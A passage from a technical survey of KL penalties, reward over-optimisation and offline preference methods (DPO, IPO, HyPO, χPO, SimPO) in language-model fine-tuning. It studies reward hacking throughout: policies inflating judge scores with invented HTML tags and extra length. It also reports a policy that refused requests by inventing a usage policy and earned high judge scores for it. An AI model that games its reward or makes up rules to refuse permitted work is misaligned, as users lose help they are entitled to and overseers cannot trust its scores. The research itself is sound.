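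A learned reward is not always accurate even near the reference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. With more data, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed the curve

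R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting level when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy's error were just normally distributed noise, independent of true quality, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

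Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the reference, not on β. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. At a given KL divergence, penalised policies reached a higher proxy score, but their gold score did not measurably improve.

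This fits the mathematics, because among policies with the same KL, the penalised objective is highest for the one with the highest proxy reward. The objective has no term for true quality, so the extra proxy reward can consist entirely of error. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

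### Tests with language models as judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, which run from 0 to 9. On a fixed test set, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with the gold judge, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Policies trained against such judges without a penalty still came to earn nearly the maximum score from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell.

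The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Based on the gold judge's scores, the policies exploited the training judge in a similar way at every weight.

This is good evidence that penalties of ordinary strength can fail, but it does not cover strong ones. A β of 0.1 was too weak to restrain the policy in the three-answer example, although the values are not directly comparable because GRPO rescales rewards. If the researchers used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the penalty would also restrain a favoured exploit poorly, because the loss's pull is capped. They trained the judge on answers from a pool of other models, so there was less reason to expect it to be accurate near this reference policy.

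The same work gives a reason to be cautious about gold judges in general. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, the gold scores kept rising. But one policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and declare the refusal correct. The gold judge scored this highly, and rewriting the judge's instructions did not fix the problem. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the strategy.

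Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. They also trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a learned reward model. They searched for the best penalty strength at each model size. The last column shows their alternative to the penalty, explained below.

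| | Starting model | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The GSM8K judge had the correct answer in its prompt, but unregularised policies still raised their scores with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The accuracy figures come from checking final answers, so they do not depend on another judge. The penalty clearly helped here, but with a rule-based reward on the same problems it lowered accuracy or made little difference.

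These results are partly compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL, whereas Ackermann and colleagues compared finished runs. A penalty can improve a finished run just by stopping drift early enough. But when Ackermann and colleagues also stopped the AlpacaFarm runs early, based on the win rate during training, the penalised runs still did better. This suggests that the penalty did more than early stopping, at least in this setting.

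### Heavy-tailed errors

In theory, a policy can exploit a reward model while staying extremely close to the reference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error. Their result depends on how fast extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit.

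For example, suppose the reference's answers score above x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1, and that very high scores are pure error. A score above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion, and such answers average 1,500. A policy that gives them 0.2% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average reward by 3. With q for the reference's probability of these answers and p for the policy's,

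KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

= 0.002 ln(2,000,000) + 0.998 ln(0.998) ≈ 0.029 − 0.002 = 0.027

| Answers that the policy favours | Reference's probability | Policy's probability | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 2% | 3.0 | 0.178 |
| Scores above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.2% | 3.0 | 0.027 |
| Scores above 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.02% | 3.0 | 0.004 |

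The gain stays the same while the KL shrinks towards zero. The β required to cancel the gain is about 110 in the middle row and about 830 in the bottom row, and it keeps rising as the answers get rarer, so no fixed β is enough. The formula for the best policy also stops working, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite. At least 98% of the answers are no better than before, so the large gain in learned reward comes with almost no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

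This trick doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed. If scores above x have probability e^(−x) under the reference policy, raising the average score by 3 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.61 nats, whichever answers the policy favours. Getting the same gain by concentrating on answers that score above 1,000 requires 2.98 nats, because the reference policy so rarely produces them. Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL also limits the gain in any light-tailed reward, and that the possible gain goes to zero as the KL does.

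The tested reward models looked light-tailed. Their scores for 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A direct search also looked for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. The best one found was so improbable under the language model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of all sequences, so better exploits may exist.

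Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training may not find the policies in the theorem, because an online run will probably never sample an answer with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training.

Heavy tails also can't explain the failures in the judge experiments, because a score between 0 and 9 has no extreme values. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, but Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. The exploit in the three-answer example has this property and works with a bounded reward. Heavy tails are a more plausible concern for rewards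 such as trading profits, which can be extreme.

### Slower drift and comparable runs

The penalty can be useful even if it only slows drift. Developers rarely have a gold score they can use to decide when to stop, and a penalised run may settle at a moderate KL instead of continuing well past the gold score's peak. Slower drift also gives developers more time to check new answers with human labellers before the reward model becomes badly wrong.

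How much drift is acceptable depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL.

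To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. They obtained these scores by picking or reweighting answers from a fixed model, so the rule still needs testing on policies that change during training.

KL from a reference model also gives developers a common scale for comparing runs of a single method, and they can measure it without applying a penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The same KL therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

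### Other ways to limit exploitation

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model, but these labels are expensive. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, and the fitted constants stay the same, the curve found by Gao and colleagues implies that the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. They derived this result but did not test it.

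Ackermann and colleagues instead steer training towards regions where the existing reward model is more accurate. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy causes a large change in reward. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

E[r(y)] − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average learned reward and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The added term penalises steep slopes and so favours flat maxima. In practice, the software computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one setup, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

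The method needs no reference model, and it beat the KL penalty in every row of the table above. Its theory assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could encourage exploitation if the reward model has flat maxima that are wrong, which they consider possible.

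They found a similar effect when they periodically reset the reference to the current policy. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, resets are equivalent to using a smaller β, but no fixed β matched the resets in practice. The training path therefore affects how much a policy exploits its reward, even when the theoretical optimum is the same.

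Another approach is to give less weight to answers that the reward model may have misjudged. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer's score from above average to below average, or the reverse. They reduce the weight of answers for which a small change is enough. This gave the best win rates in most of their tests on summarisation and instruction following. It probably offers less protection against mistakes that the reward model makes by a wide margin, since those look reliable by this measure. The reference model can also be used in the reward itself. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a reward calibrated against the reference model limited exploitation without a KL penalty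 (β = 0).

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one that adapts to each answer. The frozen starting model receives the question and the policy's answer, then either repeats the answer or corrects it with as few changes as possible. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the method penalises the policy for giving that version low probability. A good answer therefore receives little or no penalty, however far the policy has moved from its starting point.

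When Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming, runs without a constraint eventually collapsed, runs with a fixed KL penalty levelled off, and runs with the adaptive version kept improving. They had deliberately raised the learning rate until the fixed-penalty run began to collapse, then tuned that penalty, so the comparison took place under unusually unstable conditions. In a separate programming experiment with a verified reward, their method averaged 33.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 29.3% for DAPO, and took 48% longer to train.

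This is good evidence that the method prevents optimisation collapse, but weak evidence that it prevents exploitation, because Ma and colleagues used the same reward model to train and score the dialogue runs. The method also uses that model's scores to choose which corrections to keep. If the refiner removes an exploit that the reward model overrates, the corrected answer will usually score lower and be discarded. The constraint is therefore likely to be missing for answers that exploit the reward model, where it is most needed.

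## Offline preference training with the reference model inside the loss

DPO fits the policy to stored preference pairs with a loss that contains the reference model's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues derived that loss from RLHF's KL-penalised objective, and under ideal conditions the two methods have the same best policy. However, DPO does not necessarily provide whatever protection the KL penalty gives in RLHF, because it compares the policy with the reference only on the answers in the dataset.

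### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the best policy under the penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one,

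r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

The normaliser cancels here, while the reference probabilities remain because they differ between the two answers. Replacing π* with the policy in training and dividing by β gives a margin, h:

h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))

The margin measures how far training has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. DPO treats σ(βh) as the predicted probability of the label and minimises −log σ(βh). At the start the policy equals the reference, so h is 0 and the prediction is 50%. Each update then follows the direction

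β σ(−βh) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

The bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it doesn't contain the reference. The reference affects only the weight σ(−βh), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin h grows. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.12 when h reaches 20, by which point training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 485 million. For answers of 200 tokens, that is a change of only 0.1 nats per token. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

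The reference therefore slows the policy's update on each pair. An explicit penalty can move the policy back toward the reference after it has drifted, but the DPO weight never turns negative, so a pair with a single label never does this.

### Unanimous labels and IPO's bounded target

The loss does not limit the margin h when all the labels for a pair agree. If 80% of labellers prefer one answer, the opposing labels keep the margin finite, and the loss is lowest at βh = ln 4, or about 1.39. But preference datasets often contain one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. Even with five labels per pair, about a third of such pairs would get five identical labels. For a unanimous pair, the loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β, so no finite margin minimises it.

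Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The Bradley–Terry reward difference becomes infinite as a preference approaches certainty. IPO instead maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. This leads to the loss

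(h − 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at a finite margin. Suppose there are two answers, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and labellers always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 at every β. IPO's optimum gives it 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, so β still controls the distance from the reference.

Standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem in practice because developers regularise their reward models. The regularised models underfit unanimous labels and return finite rewards, which the KL penalty can counterbalance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection when it drops the reward model.

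They tested the argument on problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. DPO gave all the probability to an answer that had won every comparison, whatever the value of β. It also drove an answer's probability to zero if that answer had never won. The second failure is probably more common in real datasets, where many answers appear only once. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how often a language model gets close to such optima before training stops.

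IPO's limit can leave the model still favouring the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is relative to the reference, which may strongly favour the rejected answer to begin with. At β = 0.1, the target is a 5-nat shift towards the preferred answer. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 8 nats, perfect training still leaves that answer about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. DPO can overcome any such gap, but only because its loss sets no limit on the shift.

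Neither loss controls how far an individual answer's probability moves from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both restrict only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so the policy can still shift probability to other answers.

### A policy that fits the data and abandons the reference

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalises this gap in a proof. Its counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model produces only two of them. The numbers below illustrate the counterexample for β = 1, with the first answer's reward 1 higher than the second's.

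| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Margin between answers 1 and 2 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Another policy | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.90 | 1.0 | Infinite |

The dataset contains only pairs of answers 1 and 2. The last two policies have the same margin on every pair, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. But one of them puts 90% of its probability on an answer that the reference never gives, so its penalised reward is minus infinity.

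Song and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which holds even when the policy's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus the normalising constant, is nearly right for each known answer and not merely in the difference between them. If the implied reward is 0.1 too low for each and β is 0.1, the policy gives each answer only 37% of its proper probability, and the lost 63% goes to answer 3.

A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the KL would be finite. If the reference gave answer 3 a probability of one in a billion, the last policy's KL would be about 18 nats. The proof shows only that such policies are among those that fit the data. Training starts from the reference and may never reach them, but nothing in the loss would correct the policy if it began to move toward them.

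### Global and local coverage

Whether this matters depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the data distribution gives to the answers that the trained policy may produce. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a limit C_glo on the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), for every answer and every policy that training might return. They prove that DPO and IPO can't guarantee good performance without it. With it, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is

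J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant × C_glo × √ε

where ε is the mean squared error of the implied reward on the reference's answers. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had already argued informally that DPO needs infinite data covering all prompts and answers.

Global coverage is very hard to satisfy for text. A vocabulary of 130,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the reference must give at least one of them a probability below 10⁻⁵¹¹. If the policy could be any distribution, C_glo would have to exceed 10⁵¹¹, and the guarantee would be meaningless. Real networks are more constrained because they generalise from one answer to another. Under weaker definitions of coverage that account for this generalisation, a dataset can cover answers it doesn't contain.

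Online RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a certain KL of the reference. This is enough because the penalty keeps the policy inside that region. If every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, then

KL(π_RLHF‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

The proof is short. For the best policy under the learned reward, the KL equals the policy's average reward divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference's average reward divided by β. The KL is therefore at most the gain in average learned reward divided by β, and that gain can't exceed 2R′. The performance bound then has the same form as DPO's:

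J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ constant × C_local × √ε

C_local is never larger than C_glo, so for the same reward error this bound is at least as good as DPO's and can be much better.

Both results assume that the true reward is bounded, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the stored answers come from the reference model. The result for RLHF also assumes that training reaches the best policy and that the learned reward is bounded on every answer, including answers unlike any in its training data. Much of the difference between the methods depends on this last assumption. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same counterexample would defeat RLHF if a reward model could give answer 3 an unlimited score. They reply that developers routinely clip or normalise learned rewards, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit. This describes practice fairly, but it means the theorem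 compares unclipped DPO with clipped RLHF.

The bound is also loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL of up to 20 nats. In the earlier example with an overrated exploit, the policy that produced the exploit 42% of the time had a KL of only 3.07. An online penalty therefore prevents the unlimited drift that DPO permits, but not over-optimisation.

### Adding a KL term on fresh answers

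If DPO is weak because its loss never uses the policy's own answers, adding a term that uses them should help. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds λ·KL(π‖π_ref), estimated from answers the policy generates during training. The estimate needs no labels or reward model, only the answers' probabilities under the policy and the reference. HyPO multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π_ref), which gives the correct reverse-KL gradient.

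Models from Pythia, a family of open language models, were trained to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model's KL of 69 is at least 1.3 nats per token. The model drifted that far in a single pass through the data, with the reference in its loss. When Song and colleagues continued for five passes, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference than DPO did. The improvement in win rate is more convincing for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between runs.

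HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar setup. Song and colleagues infer from this that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new answers.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general conversation. DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares two models' answers to the same instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. HyPO also had a length penalty in these runs, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement. The extra sampling increased training time from 3 hours to 18.

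### Online and offline training compared

HyPO uses fresh answers only to measure drift, whereas a fully online method also learns from comparisons between them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss both offline and online to isolate the effect of the training answers. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the "golden" preferences for four datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the stored pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, which then compared fresh answers from the policy.

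Online training generally achieved a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL from the reference. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, even though the offline runs included a search over settings and the online runs used a single fixed configuration. Both methods' win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew, so including the reference in the loss did not prevent over-optimisation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, cite the same pattern in DPO, including in later work by Rafailov and colleagues.

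The most informative experiment trained offline on every pair saved from an online run. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order was barely better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets. The exception was a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. Light shuffling did little harm, which suggests that the answers only need to come from a policy close to the current one.

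These results seem to conflict with the coverage explanation, since both runs had the same answers available. But they don't contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues. A shuffled dataset covers the answers of the policies that produced it, while an offline policy changes differently during training and may move towards answers that none of them gave. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a more varied dataset is enough. Better answers weren't enough either: when Tang, Guo and colleagues built a dataset from the strong final policies of the online runs, offline training on it produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model.

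In the same experiments, offline policies were better than online ones at classifying which stored answer was preferred, but worse at writing answers. Across the offline runs, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A falling DPO loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is improving.

Other early comparisons had similar results. Song and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), found that PPO performed better than DPO and argued that DPO allows undesirable policies that PPO would exclude. Xiong and colleagues alternated between training with the DPO loss and labelling new answers, keeping the original model as the reference throughout. This iterative version outperformed offline DPO.

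These experiments used models that are small or old by current standards, but newer work supports the advantage of fresh answers. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy versions and improved steadily from round to round, while existing methods could get worse with more rounds. The paper also proves that a hybrid method can converge in two rounds with a carefully designed dataset chosen before training. Offline data therefore need not fail, but a dataset collected for another purpose is unlikely to have this design.

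Offline training remains in use because online training is more expensive. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes the two approaches as complementary, because online training improves coverage but requires new preference data during the run. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train research agents because online training on long tasks is expensive. It samples several attempts at each task from the supervised model and pairs the two best with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs. The supervised model is also the frozen reference, as in standard DPO.

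### Why preferred answers can become less likely

The preferred answers in the dataset became less likely in every experiment by Tang, Guo and colleagues, most clearly in the offline runs. This is consistent with the loss. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 25, the margin between the two still rises by 20.

Training on one pair in isolation usually makes the preferred answer more likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single step on one pair did this and made the rejected answer less likely. It also made answers with a similar meaning more likely and barely affected unrelated ones. With many pairs, these side effects can conflict, because making a rejected answer to one prompt less likely can do the same to a similar answer that labellers preferred for another prompt.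 A related problem arises when the two answers in a pair are similar, because the model can't easily make one less likely without doing the same to the other.

The decline can also be a sign of successful generalisation. Suppose a model can write summaries of 60, 40 or 20 words, and all it can learn is how much to favour brevity. Labellers compare only the two longer summaries and prefer the one with 40 words. If training multiplies the odds by 2.5 for every 20 words removed, the result is:

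| | 60 words | 40 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After training | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Both summaries in the dataset, including the preferred one, have become less likely. The developer wants this if the 20-word summary is the best of the three, but if that summary leaves out the main point, the policy has become worse while fitting the data well.

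Song and colleagues produced both outcomes in simulations. In the first, the dataset covered 50 of 100 possible answers, which shared features that let the model generalise. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred answers less likely and the best answer, which was not in the data, more likely. In the second, 500 answers had no features in common, and DPO moved probability towards unseen answers whose rewards were random. The decline in preferred answers is harmless only if the probability goes to good answers, so developers need to sample from the policy and check its answers.

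DPO can do harm in safety training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model that at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO could shift probability away from refusals until the model complied. Razin and colleagues found that removing preference pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations could prevent such shifts more effectively than adding a likelihood term to the loss.

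### What a likelihood term adds

The likelihood term is the SFT loss, which some versions apply to the preferred answers and others to answers from the reference. Unlike the margin, it depends on the absolute probabilities of answers. In the three-answer counterexample, the policy that moves 90% of its probability to answer 3 makes each known answer ten times less likely than the best policy does. A likelihood term on the reference's answers raises that policy's loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, relative to the best policy's, so the two no longer have the same loss.

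On answers generated by the reference, the term acts as a forward-KL penalty, but it only weakly penalises a few bad new answers. Suppose that 10% of the time a policy gives an answer to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a billion, and that it otherwise behaves like the reference. The forward KL is only about 0.11 nats, while the reverse KL is about 1.75. HyPO uses the reverse KL, so it has to generate new answers.

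Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove that adding a likelihood term to DPO doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation. Earlier guarantees for this method assumed that the set of available policies is convex, so any mixture of two policies in the set also belongs to it. Language models of a fixed architecture don't satisfy this condition. The proof concerns the worst case, so the term may still help in many runs.

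### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that KL is the wrong measure of drift for offline data, however accurately a method enforces it. What matters is how far an error in the learned reward on the reference's answers can grow on the policy's answers. If the mean squared error on the reference's answers is ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error on the policy's answers ≤ √(C × ε), with C = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and y drawn from π.

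Apart from a constant and a scale factor, C is the chi-squared divergence between the two models. Limiting C therefore limits the error directly, which a KL penalty does not do. In the earlier example with the overrated exploit, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the KL from 0.80 to 3.07, but it raised C from 4.6 to about 179. At β = 0.2 the inequality allows an average error of up to 1.27, almost exactly the gap between the learned and true rewards in that example.

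χPO is a small change to DPO. Writing z for π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO compares log z for the two answers, while χPO compares z + log z and clips the difference. The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the objective's KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's reference probability by up to about exp(R/β). The mixed penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 2 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 485 million and 21.

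The table applies both penalties to the exploit example, where the best possible true value is 1.

| | Exploit's probability, KL | True value, KL | Exploit's probability, mixed penalty | True value, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.008 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.014 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

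The same β restrains the policy more under the mixed penalty, so rows with the same β are not directly comparable. But the KL penalty does no better than about 0.69 here at any β, while the mixed penalty reaches 0.95 and works across a much wider range of settings. The example suits the chi-squared penalty because the exploit is very rare under the reference. If the best answer were equally rare, the mixed penalty would limit its probability too.

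Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy depends on how well the data covers that one policy. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training might return. With a suitable β and enough data, χPO should therefore do about as well as any policy that the data covers well, including the reference. The result suggests that over-optimisation in offline training comes at least partly from the algorithm, not just from missing data.

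The guarantee assumes that the available policies include the best one under the mixed penalty and that the optimiser minimises the loss. Its error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is already about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 5. The ideal β depends on how well the data covers the unknown best policy, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues don't know how to choose β from the data. They also prove that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular, with labellers preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

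## Offline preference training without a reference model

In DPO, the reference model contributes only one number per preference pair. Regrouping the terms of the loss makes this visible:

−log σ( β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l) − m ), with m = β log π_ref(y_w) − β log π_ref(y_l)

For each pair, the baseline m is how much the reference model favours the preferred answer over the other, and the loss depends only on how far the policy exceeds it. Reference-free methods replace m or drop it. Doing so removes less of a constraint than it would in online training, where the penalty applies to every answer the policy generates.

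### SimPO's loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace m with a constant γ and divide each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, |y|:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ )

Each answer's reward is β times its average log-probability per token. Dividing by length matters because token log-probabilities are negative, so a long answer has a lower total than a short one of the same quality. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probability partly cancels this effect. The coefficient β sets the scale of the rewards. It is usually 2 to 2.5, far above typical DPO values, but for a 100-token answer a β of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by only 0.02. The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's.

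Meng and colleagues also wanted the training reward to match how a model generates text, which involves no reference model. Among the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected answer.

The table shows the loss calculation for one invented preference pair, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the settings for the paper's Llama-3-Base runs. The preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50.

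| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer: total log-probability, average per token | −90, −0.9 | −100, −1.0 |
| Rejected answer: total log-probability, average per token | −40, −0.8 | −90, −1.8 |
| Rewards of the two answers | −1.8 and −1.6 | −2.0 and −3.6 |
| Reward difference minus γ | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Weight on the pair's next update | 0.77 | 0.35 |

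The loss has fallen by more than two thirds, although the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, therefore does not depend on where the lost probability goes. Dividing by length also changes how the pair is ranked. The preferred answer's total log-probability is still 10 nats lower than the other answer's, so without the division the pair would count as wrongly ranked and training would keep pushing up the longer answer.

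The loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so the margin γ doesn't cap the separation between the two answers as IPO's target does. A larger margin pushes the answers further apart because the updates weaken later. The weight on the update falls to 0.5 when the rewards are equal if γ = 0, and when the average log-probabilities differ by 0.5 nats per token if γ = 1.

### ORPO and its supervised term

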